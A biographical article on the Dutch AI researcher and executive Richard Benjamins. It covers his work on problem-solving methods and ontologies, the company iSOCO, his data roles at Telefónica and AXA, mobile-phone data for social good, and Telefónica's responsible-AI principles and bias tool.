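# Richard Benjamins: a professional biography

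## Doctorate in Amsterdam and research on reusable reasoning methods

Victor Richard Benjamins (born 1964) is a Dutch researcher and executive in artificial intelligence who lives in Madrid, according to LID Publishing's author page, *Richard Benjamins*. He took a doctorate in Amsterdam in 1993, then worked in academic research, and in 1999 co-founded iSOCO, a Spanish AI company. He later held senior data posts at the telecoms company Telefónica and the insurer AXA, led Telefónica's work on responsible AI until March 2024, and co-founded OdiseIA, a Spanish observatory of AI's social and ethical effects, according to the European innovation organisation EIT Digital's announcement of his appointment as chair of its supervisory board.

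### Why expert systems were slow to build

Benjamins first worked on knowledge-based systems, or expert systems, which are programs that solve problems with explicitly written knowledge, such as rules, instead of patterns learned from data. In the early 1980s an engineer usually built one by interviewing a specialist, writing the answers as if-then rules, and giving the rules to a general program that chained them together. This worked for small prototypes but often failed for large commercial systems. *Knowledge Engineering*, a 1998 survey of the field by Studer, Benjamins and Fensel, compares this failure to the "software crisis" of the late 1960s, when the techniques used for small academic programs did not scale up to large, long-lived ones.

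The rules were part of the problem. In MYCIN, an early program for medical diagnosis, they mixed facts about the causes of a disease with advice on strategy, such as considering common causes first. Anyone who wanted to change the strategy had to pick it out from among the medical facts, and the rules included too little justification to help. The interviews were also a problem, because experts cannot state much of what they know. That knowledge lies in their skills, so an engineer who only collects statements will miss it.

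Researchers in knowledge engineering, the discipline of building and maintaining knowledge-based systems methodically, responded by treating the job as modelling. The engineer builds a model, tests it, and revises it, keeping the reasoning steps separate from the facts. The model should get results like the expert's, but it need not copy the expert's thinking.

There was some evidence that this separation was possible. The American researcher William Clancey had compared a set of early expert systems, written in different formalisms for different purposes, and found the same pattern of reasoning in them, which he named heuristic classification. Studer and colleagues illustrate it with a feverish patient. The program abstracts a reading of 41 °C to "high temperature", matches that to a broad kind of explanation, "infection", and refines the explanation to a particular disease, influenza. None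 of these three steps is specific to medicine. A problem-solving method is a reusable description of such a pattern. It specifies the reasoning steps for a type of task, their order, and the roles that facts play in them ("observable", "solution"), and leaves the facts of any one field to be filled in later.

### The doctorate

Benjamins received his doctorate from the University of Amsterdam's Faculty of Psychology on 4 June 1993 with the thesis "Problem solving methods for diagnosis", according to his entry in the university's register of academics, *V.R. Benjamins, 1964*. B.J. Wielinga supervised the thesis, with W.N.H. Jansweijer as assistant supervisor. Wielinga helped develop CommonKADS, a methodology for building knowledge-based systems, and Benjamins used this methodology for years afterwards.

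Later biographies from CDP, an environmental non-profit, and the International Institute of Communications (*Dr Richard Benjamins*) call the degree a PhD in cognitive science. That label is not unreasonable for a thesis on reasoning from a psychology faculty, but the register's keywords are instead artificial intelligence, diagnostics, reasoning and expert systems.

### Tasks, methods and assumptions

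The thesis belongs to a series of works that runs from 1991, when it began with articles on how to model a device in order to diagnose it, to 1997. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the titles under *V. Richard Benjamins*. *Constructing Planners through Problem-Solving Methods* (Benjamins, Nunes de Barros and Valente, 1996), on the related problem of planning, explains the vocabulary most clearly. It defines a task by its goal, inputs and outputs, and a method as a way to reach the goal. Some methods achieve the goal directly, while others split the task into subtasks, each with several possible methods of its own. The result is a tree in which tasks and methods alternate.

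Diagnosis can be divided into three subtasks: establishing that something is wrong, generating hypotheses that would explain it, and gathering further observations until few enough hypotheses are left. Each subtask can be done in more than one way, and which ways are usable depends on the system's knowledge. Benjamins called the requirements on this knowledge assumptions. An availability assumption requires that a certain kind of knowledge exists, for instance a model of which faults cause which symptoms. A property assumption requires that knowledge to have a certain property, for instance that the causal model contains no loops.

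A car that will not start can serve as an illustration (it is not an example from Benjamins's papers).

1. **Detect the symptom.** One method compares what happens when the driver turns the key with what ought to happen. It assumes a description of normal behaviour. Another simply accepts the driver's complaint, and assumes a reliable driver.
2. **Generate hypotheses.** One method looks the symptom up in a table of usual causes: flat battery, broken starter motor, empty tank. It assumes that a mechanic has compiled such a table. Another traces the wiring back from the silent starter motor and suspects every component on the way, which assumes a wiring diagram.
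3. **Discriminate between them.** One method picks the cheapest informative test, such as switching on the headlights, and assumes known costs. If the lights shine brightly, the battery is probably fine. Another swaps in a new battery, and assumes a spare one and a battery that the mechanic can reach.

In the second step, a garage with thirty years of repair records but no diagrams would use the table, while the maker of a new model, with diagrams but no repair history, would trace the wiring. Both would follow the same overall method, and neither would have to write a diagnostic program from scratch.

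According to Studer and colleagues, the most extensive library of this kind for diagnosis contains 38 methods for 14 tasks. They identify it only by a reference number, but it is almost certainly Benjamins's own. He also presented the thesis work in a journal article, *Problem-Solving Methods for Diagnosis and their Role in Knowledge Acquisition* (Benjamins, 1996). An engineer who has chosen a method can use its assumptions as a list of the knowledge to collect, the practical benefit that the second half of the title points to.

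Benjamins built TINA, a tool that takes an engineer's description of a domain and returns the combinations of methods whose assumptions the domain meets. The engineer can also name a combination, and TINA returns what it requires. If nothing fits, TINA can relax some assumptions and list the ones that remain unmet. It uses a grammar, written in the programming language Prolog, that generates legal combinations of methods just as a grammar of English generates legal sentences. The assumptions are conditions on the grammar's rules.

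In the 1996 paper, Benjamins, Nunes de Barros and Valente applied TINA to planning, the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. They argued that the classical planning programs all share one method, which is to propose a step, criticise the plan so far, and modify it, though some programs skip one or two of these. When they described one type of planning domain to TINA, it produced four applicable strategies. This is decent evidence that the matching works, but the experiments did not measure whether engineers build planners faster with the tool. Like its sources, the library is limited to a single agent, a world that nobody else changes, and actions that take no time.

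Studer and colleagues also acknowledged a drawback of reuse. A more general method suits more fields but takes more work to adapt to any one of them. When a method does not fit, the engineer can acquire the missing knowledge, assume that the method's requirement holds, or settle for a weaker version of the task. For the car, the weaker task might be to name the faulty subsystem instead of the faulty part.

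### The academic posts

Benjamins's biographies list his university posts without dates. EIT Digital and CDP both name the Technical University of Madrid and the universities of Amsterdam, São Paulo and Paris-South. EIT Digital leaves out the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of CSIC, the Spanish research council, at Bellaterra near Barcelona. But that post is the best documented outside Amsterdam, because Benjamins gave the institute's address on his papers.

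In the 1996 planning paper, Benjamins listed only Amsterdam as his affiliation, where he belonged to the department of Social Science Informatics. In October 1997 he appeared under both Amsterdam and the CSIC institute in a list of research groups that joined a new project at that month's European knowledge acquisition workshop in Catalonia. He edited the workshop's proceedings with Enric Plaza of the CSIC institute. He still had both affiliations in March 1998, when Benjamins, Fensel and colleagues (1998) acknowledged Dutch research funding and a Marie Curie grant from the European Commission for his work. By October 1998 he was again listing only Amsterdam.

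The other three posts are harder to date. In January 1996 he took part in a workshop near Paris, which he summarised for a journal, and in the same year he published with the French researcher Christine Pierret-Golbreich, so a stay at Paris-South around then is plausible. From 1998 he wrote regularly with Asunción Gómez-Pérez of the Technical University of Madrid. However, co-writing papers does not show that he held a post at a co-author's university. None of the papers from these years gives an address in São Paulo.

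The biographies also differ on how much he has published. CDP credits him with over 100 scientific articles, and EIT Digital with over 150 publications. The dblp list, which covers only computer science and is incomplete even there, had 87 entries in October 2025, including edited volumes and preprints.

### The 1998 survey and the definition of an ontology

Benjamins wrote the survey *Knowledge Engineering* with Rudi Studer and Dieter Fensel, both of the University of Karlsruhe. It covers about fifteen years of the field, and much of it is about separating reasoning from facts. CommonKADS, for example, divides a model of expertise into three layers. The domain layer holds the facts, the inference layer the steps of the problem-solving method, and the task layer the goals and the control over the steps. In principle, an engineer can then change the method without changing the facts, or reuse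 the method in another field.

In practice the separation is never perfect, because how people intend to use knowledge affects how they write it down. Researchers called this the interaction problem. It is one reason Benjamins and his colleagues put so much effort into assumptions, which at least make this dependence visible.

Methods made reasoning reusable, and ontologies did the same for facts. AI researchers borrowed the word "ontology" from the branch of philosophy concerned with what exists. Studer and colleagues define an ontology as "a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualisation" and explain each term. A *conceptualisation* is an abstract model of some part of the world, made by picking out the concepts that matter. In medicine, these might be diseases and symptoms, with causation as the relation between them. *Explicit* means that the concepts and the constraints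 on their use are defined, for instance that a disease cannot cause itself. *Formal* means that a machine can read the result, which rules out ordinary prose. *Shared* means that a group accepts it, not just one person.

Most of the wording was older. Tom Gruber had defined an ontology in 1993 as "an explicit specification of a conceptualisation", and Pim Borst and colleagues had added that the specification is formal and the conceptualisation shared. In *Exploring Ontologies*, an independent survey from 2000, Kalfoglou traces the same history, calls Gruber's version the most widely cited, and credits Studer and colleagues with the explanation of the terms, which he quotes at length. Benjamins and his co-authors cited the earlier definitions as their basis. They combined these definitions and explained what each word commits the user to, and they claimed no larger contribution.

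The hardest requirement to meet was that an ontology be "shared". Studer and colleagues complained that people were calling any hierarchy of terms an ontology, even if it contained no constraints and nobody had agreed on it. They said that who has to agree depends on how the ontology will be used. If a hospital builds an ontology of one disease for its own staff, only the doctors involved have to agree. An ontology for a nationwide network of library databases needs agreement across the whole country.

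### (KA)2: an ontology that researchers built of themselves

Benjamins and Fensel tested the requirement for consensus with their own colleagues through the Knowledge Annotation Initiative of the Knowledge Acquisition Community, or (KA)2, which started at the October 1997 workshop. Its members were to agree on an ontology of their own field, mark up their home pages with its terms, and let a program answer questions from the pages. At the first meeting, seventeen groups signed up to annotate pages. Benjamins became "managing agent", one of seven coordinators.

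In *Community is Knowledge! in (KA)2*, Benjamins and Fensel thought a single ontology for the whole web was neither feasible nor desirable, because everybody would have to share one view of the world. They considered a research community a more reasonable size, though even its members had to work to reach agreement. For example, a Dutch author might write the rule "whoever supervises a doctoral student is a full professor", because only full professors could officially do so in the Netherlands. The rule would be false in Spain, where anyone with a doctorate could supervise a doctoral student.

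Their first version had eight linked parts, for people, projects, publications, organisations, events, research topics, research products and research groups. The part for people had 10 classes and 23 relations. Although the project came out of research on reuse, the designers started from scratch instead of using some ready-made ontologies on the server they worked with, because they wanted something simple enough for busy colleagues to apply.

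Researchers annotated a page by adding invisible attributes to its code, which marked one piece of text as a surname, for example, and another as an affiliation. Ontobroker, a program from Karlsruhe, collected the marked facts and reasoned over them with the ontology, so it could give answers that no page contained. For example, if a researcher's page listed a cooperation with a colleague who had annotated nothing, Ontobroker concluded that the colleague was also a researcher, because the ontology allowed cooperation only between researchers. The designers preferred this to using the rule to check for errors, which they thought unsuitable for the open web. The drawback was that a careless annotation produced a false fact instead of a warning.

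In *Knowledge Management through Ontologies*, Benjamins, Fensel and Gómez Pérez (1998) estimated that annotating five pages by hand took roughly an hour. They hoped that academics would do this work because it made their research easier to find. They also proposed the same technique for company intranets, to help a multinational find out which of its employees knows what. For example, if only senior managers may lead projects and Mr Paton leads one, the system can infer his rank without anyone having entered it. The proposal is technically convincing, but employees have less incentive to annotate, since they gain less from publicity than researchers who want citations.

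The team published a mid-term report in *Building Ontologies for the Internet* (Benjamins, Fensel and colleagues, 1999), and researchers on the project later looked for ways to automate part of the annotation. (KA)2 had tried to add machine-readable meaning to web content, which the Semantic Web project soon proposed to do on a far larger scale.

### UPML and the later course of the research

Every research group described its problem-solving methods in its own notation, so a method from one library was of little use in another. UPML, the Unified Problem-Solving Method Development Language, was meant as a common way to describe reusable reasoning components. An engineer describes the task, the method and the domain knowledge separately, then adds connecting pieces that translate between them, so that a general method can be used in a particular field without being rewritten. Benjamins presented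 UPML in 1999 with Fensel, Enrico Motta and Wielinga. That year he also published on software agents that would find suitable methods on the internet and broker them to users. The full journal account of UPML appeared in 2003, with fourteen authors from the main groups in the field.

A 1997 doctoral thesis from Benjamins's old department in Amsterdam, *Automated configuration of problem solving methods in diagnosis*, continued the work on diagnosis by having a program assemble the methods itself. The phrase "problem-solving method" disappears after 2003 from the titles that dblp lists for Benjamins, while ontologies and the Semantic Web appear in them for another decade, mostly in applications from his years at iSOCO. The trade-off between general and usable methods probably contributed to this shift. A library of reasoning steps is worthwhile only for somebody who builds many knowledge-based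 systems, whereas any organisation with scattered documents could use an agreed vocabulary. In 2010, he and four co-authors published a system that built on the earlier work, for acquiring and reasoning with knowledge about processes.

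## Co-founding iSOCO and running data at Telefónica and AXA

In 1999 Benjamins co-founded iSOCO, short for Intelligent Software Components, to sell software components based on AI. The company was a spin-off of the CSIC's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona, where he had done research. According to CSIC's *Knowledge-based companies to cross the Valley of Death* (2025), it was the first company the research council created, and about 170 have followed.

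The best-documented founder is Francisco J. Martín, then a doctoral student at the institute under Enric Plaza, with whom Benjamins had edited the proceedings of the 1997 workshop. Martín ran iSOCO as president and chief executive until September 2002, when he took a sabbatical and went back to finish his doctorate. The profile *Francisco J. Martin* (2009) calls him the founder and mentions no partners. The evidence that Benjamins was a co-founder comes from his own biographies, such as the one at CDP.

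Insurance Journal (2017), in a report on a later appointment, lists Benjamins as director and board member of iSOCO from 2000 to 2007. It also lists his academic posts until 2000, first in São Paulo, then at Paris-South, then at the CSIC institute, and finally as an assistant professor in Amsterdam. He therefore probably helped to set up iSOCO before he joined it full time.

iSOCO grew to around 100 employees, with offices in Barcelona, Madrid and Valencia. Insurance Journal describes it as a "sourcing company", which is an odd label for an AI spin-off. A press release that iSOCO issued around 2011, after Benjamins had left, accounts for it: the company had one business area for managing content and another for "sourcing transformation", plus a research centre. Benjamins's publications from these years belong to the content and research side.

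### The national computing award

CDP's biography adds that iSOCO received "the National Award for Computer Science" for Benjamins's work, but gives no year or more specific reason. The most likely candidate is the company prize in the Premios Nacionales de Informática, Spain's national computing awards. *Premios Nacionales de Informática 2013* (2014), a statement from SCIE, the Spanish scientific society for computing, dates the start of these awards to 2005. By 2013 the company prize was named Mare Nostrum, and the jury considered investment in research, commercial record and international standing. This identification is a guess, but if it is right, iSOCO won the award in 2005 or later. Martín's profile mentions two other prizes, both from 2003, one for the best research and development company at the Internet Global Congress and the other for first place in an agent technology competition.

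### Applying ontologies for clients

At iSOCO, Benjamins applied ontologies, the agreed machine-readable vocabularies he had worked on as an academic, in other organisations. Between 2002 and 2007 he co-wrote papers whose titles in dblp refer to a newspaper's digital archive, a portal for international affairs, a search engine for municipal services, cultural heritage, and a system for tracking employees' skills.

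The banking projects were closest to his earlier research. One was an agent to notify customers about overdrafts, built with semantic web services. These are online programs with machine-readable descriptions of what they do, so other software can find and combine them. In Amsterdam he had worked on agents that would find suitable reasoning methods on the internet in much the same way.

### Iuriservice: answering new judges' questions

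Iuriservice, the iSOCO project with the fullest public record, was a system for judges in their first post, who have practical questions that a legal database is not designed to answer. Benjamins first published on it in 2003 with Pompeu Casanovas, of the Autonomous University of Barcelona, and others. It then became a case study in SEKT, a European Commission-funded research project on semantic technology.

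*After Analysis* (Casanovas, Vallbé and colleagues, 2006), the project's final report on the case, describes the software as an "iFAQ", an intelligent list of frequently asked questions. Researchers collected the questions during fieldwork in Spanish courts in 2004 and 2005, and a team of experienced magistrates at the Spanish Judicial School wrote the answers. The software was designed to recognise when a new question had the same meaning as a stored one.

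Suppose a judge on night duty types "A woman says her husband beat her, and she wants him kept away. What do I do?" and the stored question is "How should a duty judge handle a request for a protection order in a case of gender violence?" The two share almost no significant words, so an ordinary keyword search would probably miss the match.

1. **Clean up the wording.** The system reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "beat" and "beaten" count as the same word.
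2. **Find the topic.** An ontology of question topics narrows the search, in this case to gender violence, and the system can ignore stored questions about, say, court staff.
3. **Compare meanings.** A second ontology, of professional judicial knowledge, connects a husband's beating with gender violence and "kept away" with a protection order. The typed question and the stored one now share concepts, even though they do not share words.
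4. **Return the answer.** The judge gets the text that the magistrates wrote for the stored question, and can go on to related court rulings.

The rulings had their own ontologies, one for their topics and another for annotating them in bulk. By the end of 2006, the team had added a tool to search and browse 16,500 legal documents.

Iuriservice only retrieved answers that magistrates had written, so judges could trust an answer as much as they trusted those magistrates. But it had no good answer to a question unless someone had asked a similar one during the fieldwork, and it could miss an answer it did have if the ontology lacked a connection.

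Building the ontologies took a lot of work. In (KA)2, researchers had designed the vocabulary by hand. Casanovas and colleagues used the program Text2Onto to extract candidate terms from the collected questions, and OntoGen to help organise the topics. People still had to settle what the terms meant, so the team used DILIGENT, a method for developing an ontology among people who work in different places.

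Evaluators reviewed the prototype's interface with a checklist, then worked through typical tasks step by step to see where a user would get stuck. Real users then tried the system on set cases and filled in a questionnaire after each. The developers changed the interface based on these tests. They also spent much of the final year on response time, and compared the system's speed with and without caching (storing results for reuse). In 2007 Casellas, Casanovas, Benjamins and others presented a study of the system's performance, *Semantic enhancement for legal information retrieval*, at the main international conference on AI and law.

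Iuriservice was still a prototype at the end of 2006. Even with good search results and a usable interface, it had to be in regular use before anyone could tell whether it helped judges in court. On 27 November 2006, Benjamins, Casanovas and John Davies of BT presented it at the Judicial School. The school's governing board agreed to let trainee judges test it and to introduce it there during 2007, with a new government grant because the European project was over. If that went well, every judge in a first post would get access through the judiciary's intranet. Benjamins left iSOCO the same year.

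### The first decade at Telefónica

Benjamins joined Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company, in 2007. Until 2011 he was still publishing on semantic technology, including a handbook chapter on why businesses do or do not adopt it, although his biographies describe the decade from 2007 as one spent in big data and analytics. He ran global programmes in business intelligence, the analysis of a company's own data to support its decisions, and then became director of business intelligence at Telefónica Digital, the company's new digital branch. From 2014 to 2016 he was its parent company's group director of business intelligence and big data, according to Insurance Journal.

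He saw this as work in the same field. In an interview, Huawei's *Telefónica Builds a Better World With Ethical AI* (2019), he said that he had always worked on "intelligent information processing" and that only the name had changed over the years. One of his 2014 conference papers, *The Voice of the Customer for Digital Telcos*, gives this some support, since it appeared at a Semantic Web conference. But the methods did change. An ontology contains knowledge that people have written down, while most of the systems he describes in the interview find patterns in data.

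In the interview he divides Telefónica's uses of data and AI into three areas. The first is the company's own operations, for example predicting which customers are about to leave, planning where to extend the mobile network, and managing the vans that take technicians to customers' homes. The second is customer service, where customers talk to a program that can look up their account. The third is selling other organisations insights from Telefónica's data, such as how many people pass a shop or how tourists move around a region.

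The third area got its own unit, LUCA, in October 2016. Two years later, LUCA had worked with more than 150 corporate customers in over 20 countries, The Fast Mode reported. Benjamins was LUCA's director of external positioning and "Big Data for Social Good".

### Big Data for Social Good

By his account, Benjamins founded Big Data for Social Good around 2016. Telefónica's existing corporate responsibility departments wanted practical projects with humanitarian organisations such as UNICEF. The new area would offer those organisations, usually at a special rate, the kind of insight that LUCA sold to companies.

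A phone regularly connects to nearby antennas, and the operator records which ones. Analysts can remove the names, group the antennas into districts and count how many phones move from each district to every other, which produces a table of origins and destinations. Suppose 600 phones are in one town at night and in another during the day. If the operator has 40% of the market, this suggests about 1,500 travellers. The estimate assumes that the operator's customers travel like everybody else. It also leaves out people without phones, who in a poor region may be the people an aid agency most wants to find.

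In the Huawei interview, Benjamins describes several uses of such counts:

- After an earthquake or flood, movement differs from that of a normal day, and the difference shows UNICEF which places the disaster has affected.
- During an epidemic, the table helps to predict where an infection will spread next, because people's usual journeys are very stable.
- In Colombia, Telefónica worked with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to estimate where people had gone after leaving Venezuela, or after losing their livelihoods to climate change. Such moves are often unofficial, so the government has trouble tracking them.
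- In Spain, the team had begun to combine phone data with government data to study child poverty.

He gives no figures for any of these. *Telco Big Data and Healthcare*, a set of slides from his time at LUCA, does give figures for an older example, the swine flu outbreak in Mexico. The authorities there first issued an alert, then closed some facilities, then shut down more. Phone data showed that the shutdown of key infrastructure cut mobility by 10 to 30%, and Benjamins puts the resulting drop in the spread of the disease at 10%.

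The first figure is more reliable because an operator can compare movement during the closures with movement on ordinary days. The second has to come from a model, since nobody could observe the same outbreak without the closures. The outbreak was in 2009, about seven years before Benjamins founded the area, so the case shows what phone data can do but is not one of the area's own results.

The slides also explain why he thought governments needed companies' data. The United Nations had set 17 development goals for 2030, with 241 indicators to measure progress. Countries regularly produced data for only 98 of these indicators. For another 50 there was a method but no data, and for 78 there was no international method. Among projects that used big data to fill such gaps, phone data was the most common source, just ahead of satellite images.

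### Group Chief Data Officer at AXA

The insurer AXA appointed Benjamins group chief data officer, effective 2 May 2017. He also became head of its Data Innovation Lab. His job was to steer the group's data strategy and manage data governance, and he reported to Benoît Claveranne, the chief transformation officer, according to Insurance Journal.

Philippe Marie-Jeanne, an earlier holder of the post, already headed the lab when AXA appointed him group chief data officer in 2015. According to Insurance Journal (2015), he was responsible for the global data strategy, for developing chief data officers in the local and regional businesses, and for the group's position on privacy and on the design of its data systems. So a large part of the job was coordinating companies that each had their own data and managers.

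Benjamins still held both posts in mid-November 2017, when he spoke at the École Polytechnique, near Paris, on creating value from data for business and society, according to AXA's *Making the most of Data Science in insurance* (2017). Roland Scharrer started as the group's chief technology innovation officer and chief data officer in January 2018, according to a profile in Insurance Business, so Benjamins held the post for about eight months. That is very little time to change how a multinational insurer uses data, and the published accounts describe his duties but not any results.

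In 2018 he appeared in the DataIQ 100, a list of influential people in data-driven business. He was probably back at Telefónica that year. *The challenges of working with data*, a podcast page from around then, mentions the listing and already calls him Telefónica's data and AI ambassador. The first firmly dated record of his return is the Huawei interview of April 2019, which gives the same title and places him at LUCA again. His job was now to make the company's use of data and AI sustainable "from a societal and ethical perspective", and it soon centred on Telefónica's AI principles.

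### Sharing company data with governments

In the 2019 interview Benjamins also complained that data sharing was one-sided. Governments publish much of their data for anyone to use, but few companies let governments use theirs, even to deal with disasters or poverty. He served on the European Commission's expert group on business-to-government data sharing. In its final report, in February 2020, the group recommended that organisations appoint "data stewards" to handle requests for data and that the Commission consider EU rules for this kind of sharing. His biographies mention his membership but not what he contributed.

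A month later the pandemic made the argument more urgent. Benjamins was one of 24 authors, led by Nuria Oliver, of *Mobile phone data and COVID-19: Missing an opportunity?* (2020). They argued that phone data could help governments choose measures against the virus, such as physical distancing, and then check whether they were working. The data had proved useful in earlier epidemics, yet authorities hardly used it. They wanted countries to set up mixed groups of experts for this work and to involve public authorities from the start.

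The obvious objection is privacy. Deleting the names from phone records does not make them anonymous. Very few people share both a home and a workplace, so someone who knows where a person lives and works can often find that person's record. A government that obtained such records during an emergency might also keep them afterwards.

Supporters of data sharing reply that epidemiologists rarely need individual records. To see whether a lockdown has reduced travel between two cities, they need the number of trips, which the operator can calculate and share without the underlying records. The operator can also withhold very small counts, since a count of one may reveal one person's trip. This is a good answer for the uses Benjamins describes, which all depend on the movement of groups. It does not cover contact tracing, which aims to find individuals, and it still requires the public to trust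 the operator.

### "A Data-Driven Company"

*A Data-Driven Company* (Benjamins, 2021) draws 21 lessons for large organisations from his experience as a manager. The book follows a company through the stages of adopting data and AI, and sets out the advantages and drawbacks of the options at each stage. Twenty other practitioners, from companies including AXA, Telefónica, Santander and Vodafone, add their views. Editions in Spanish, Chinese and Turkish followed.

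Among other things, it discusses how to organise a data team, how to pay for it and how to measure its results. His own career shows why there is no single way to organise one. At AXA, the chief data officer reported to the chief operating officer in 2015 and to the chief transformation officer in 2017. A team close to operations is near the people who produce and use the data, while one under a transformation chief has a clearer mandate to change how those people work but may be further from the daily business. In either position, the team depends on other departments, which own most of the data.

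Telefónica can measure the value of some uses of data more easily than others. When LUCA sells an analysis to a city council, the value appears as revenue. When a model predicts that a customer is about to leave and the customer stays after a phone call, it is unclear whether the model and the call made the difference, because the customer might have stayed anyway. To find out, the company has to leave some similar customers uncalled and compare the two groups. A manager with sales targets may not want to do that, but without the comparison a data team has trouble defending its budget.

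## AI strategy and the responsible-AI method at Telefónica

### Two posts between 2019 and 2024

Benjamins was still Telefónica's data and AI ambassador in April 2019. He then became its Chief AI and Data Strategist. He held that title in June 2022, when he was a guest on The AI in Business Podcast episode *Five Elements of an Enterprise AI Strategy*. By 13 March 2024 he was Chief Responsible AI Officer, according to Europea Media's report of a talk he gave that day at Universidad Europea. EIT Digital dates his departure to the same month.

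Benjamins's job as strategist concerned how Telefónica should collect data and use AI. On the podcast he also discussed making ethics and governance part of the strategy, and using small projects to build support for larger ones. According to Telefónica's biography, as Chief Responsible AI Officer he was responsible for the ethical use of AI, which was part of an area he had founded called "AI for Society and Environment". But he had published most of his work on responsible AI, the practice of finding and reducing an AI system's social and ethical harms, while he was strategist or earlier.

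As a member of MIT Sloan's expert panel on responsible AI, he had also suggested that companies appoint a chief responsible AI officer, perhaps temporarily, to bring their technical teams together with the people who handle social and environmental goals. That role was similar to his own second post.

Several other people at Telefónica have had roles in this work, none with Benjamins's title. Raúl Avedillo, of the data protection office, is responsible for the group's AI governance, according to an undated company profile. Joaquina Salado, Head of AI Ethics at Telefónica Innovación Digital, now leads the governance and responsible-AI strategy, according to her MWC Barcelona biography. María García Gutiérrez, an AI director in the chief data office, runs the governance framework, according to her Telefónica profile.

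### The principles of October 2018

Telefónica published its AI principles on 30 October 2018, after its Executive Committee approved them. The company said in its press release that day that it was one of the first in the world to have such guidelines. The claim is fair, since the European Commission's guidelines came about six months later. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019), an independent survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, lists the principles. Benjamins later described the drafting as a joint effort by several departments, so he was not the sole author.

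Telefónica's *AI Principles of Telefonica* (2018) contains four principles and a commitment about suppliers:

- **Fair AI.** Applications should not discriminate by race, religion, gender, disability or any other personal condition. Developers who tune a model should consider what its errors do to people in the field concerned, as well as how many errors it makes.
- **Transparent and explainable AI.** The company tells people which data a system uses and why, and whether they are dealing with a machine. If a decision significantly affects someone's life, the company must understand the logic behind it, even when it bought the system from someone else.
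- **Human-centric AI.** Systems stay under human control and must not harm human rights. The company also promises to work against fake news and technology addiction as far as it can.
- **Privacy and security by design.** Here the principles mostly refer to rules that the company already had.
- **Partners and third parties.** Telefónica reserves a contractual right to check what suppliers tell it about their data and logic.

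### Responsible AI by Design

Many companies published AI principles in these years, but fewer explained how they would apply them, a gap that *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) describes. Telefónica was one that did, with a method that Benjamins, Barbado and Sierra presented in *Responsible AI by Design in Practice* (2019). The method consists of the principles, a set of questions, technical tools, training, and a scheme of responsibilities. In *Towards organizational guidelines for the responsible use of AI* (2020), Benjamins added details about who deals with problems.

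Suppose a product manager wants a model that decides which customers may pay for a phone in instalments (an invented case).

1. **Training.** She takes an online course of about an hour on how machine learning works, how bias arises, and what the principles require. The course has more technical detail for engineers than for other staff. Telefónica's own guide to the method also mentions a light version, made up of three ten-minute modules.
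2. **Questionnaire.** While the product is still at the design stage, she answers 12 questions online that cover all the principles. AI specialists and human rights experts wrote them together. She receives recommendations and a list of issues to resolve, which the European Commission's comparable checklist did not provide. The company keeps a log of every completed questionnaire.
3. **Tools.** She cannot answer some of the questions without software, for example whether a harmless-looking variable such as a postcode stands in for ethnic origin. Telefónica offers its own tools and free ones such as IBM's AI Fairness 360.
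4. **Responsible AI Champion.** If she still has a doubt, she takes it to the Champion, the employee to whom product teams bring ethical questions first.
5. **Expert group.** If the two of them cannot settle the matter, it goes to a group of specialists from several disciplines.
6. **Responsible Business Office.** Directors from the relevant departments take over if the issue could damage the company's reputation.

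The condition for the last step, a risk to the company's reputation, is a weak point. A model may harm a small group of customers without anyone outside the company noticing, so there is little risk to its reputation. The questionnaire covers human rights, and the expert group may well fix such a problem. But if the experts and the product manager disagree, the guide provides no clear way to take the problem to the directors on grounds of harm alone.

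### Why self-control came before committees

Benjamins and his co-authors wanted product teams to check their own work at first. They argued that committees slow a company down while competitors are quickly adding AI to their products. They also expected that employees who understood the risks and had suitable tools would change the company's culture more than a layer of controls would. In their view, the checks might delay a launch slightly but would make the public more likely to accept the product.

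In Wharton's *Dr. Richard Benjamins discusses Telefónica's journey towards responsible AI*, an interview released in April 2024, he distinguished between permission-based and problem-based ethics committees. Judging by the names, a permission-based committee must approve a project before it goes ahead, while a problem-based one considers only the cases that people bring to it. Telefónica's expert group was problem-based. He also said that few people have expertise in AI ethics, which is a practical argument for this arrangement, because a handful of experts cannot review every product of a multinational. He added that the amount of oversight a company needs depends on how far it has built AI into its business.

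The method relies on the product manager to raise doubts. If she has a deadline and sees no problem, nobody else looks at the model, and the people who know least about bias are the least likely to notice a problem. The log helps somewhat, because others can inspect the answers later.

The method also took longer to establish than the early papers suggest. In 2020 Benjamins wrote that employees "need to complete" the questionnaire. But according to the company's account of its governance framework, Telefónica tested the Champions, the expert group and a way of evaluating products in a pilot that began in 2022. It did not approve internal rules binding the whole group until 1 December 2023, and it planned to introduce them gradually. Under these rules the business areas still classify their own systems and apply the requirements, but the compliance departments manage the process. Benjamins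 left less than four months after the company approved the rules.

### Luca Ethics: a separate threshold for each group

Luca Ethics is Telefónica's tool for finding and reducing bias in models that sort people into categories, such as "accept" and "refuse". It first measures the bias in several ways. Then it adjusts each group's decision threshold, which is the score a person needs to be accepted. The goal is equal true-positive rates, a criterion researchers call equal opportunity, which means that people who deserve a "yes" are equally likely to get one whichever group they belong to.

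In the invented instalment case, the model scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to pay. Groups A and B each have 200 applicants, of whom 100 would pay and 100 would not. At first everyone needs a score of 60.

| | Group A, threshold 60 | Group B, threshold 60 | Group B, threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good payers accepted (of 100) | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Bad payers accepted (of 100) | 20 | 15 | 35 |
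| All applicants accepted (of 200) | 100 | 75 | 115 |
| Share of accepted applicants who pay | 80% | 80% | 70% |

With a single threshold, a good payer has an 80% chance of getting the phone in group A but only a 60% chance in group B. The tool lowers group B's threshold to 50, which makes the two rates equal. Accuracy stays the same, because the model classifies 145 of the 200 people in group B correctly at either threshold.

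However, the change gives twenty more people in group B a phone they will not pay for, which is bad for the company and possibly for them, if they end up in debt. It also breaks another kind of fairness, because accepted applicants are no longer equally reliable in both groups.

Benjamins and colleagues say that no model can satisfy equal acceptance rates, equal error rates and equal reliability of a "yes" all at once. This is true whenever the groups differ in how often they pay. In the example, the groups pay equally often, but the criteria can't all be met because the scores separate good payers from bad ones less well in group B. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, though better data about group B might.

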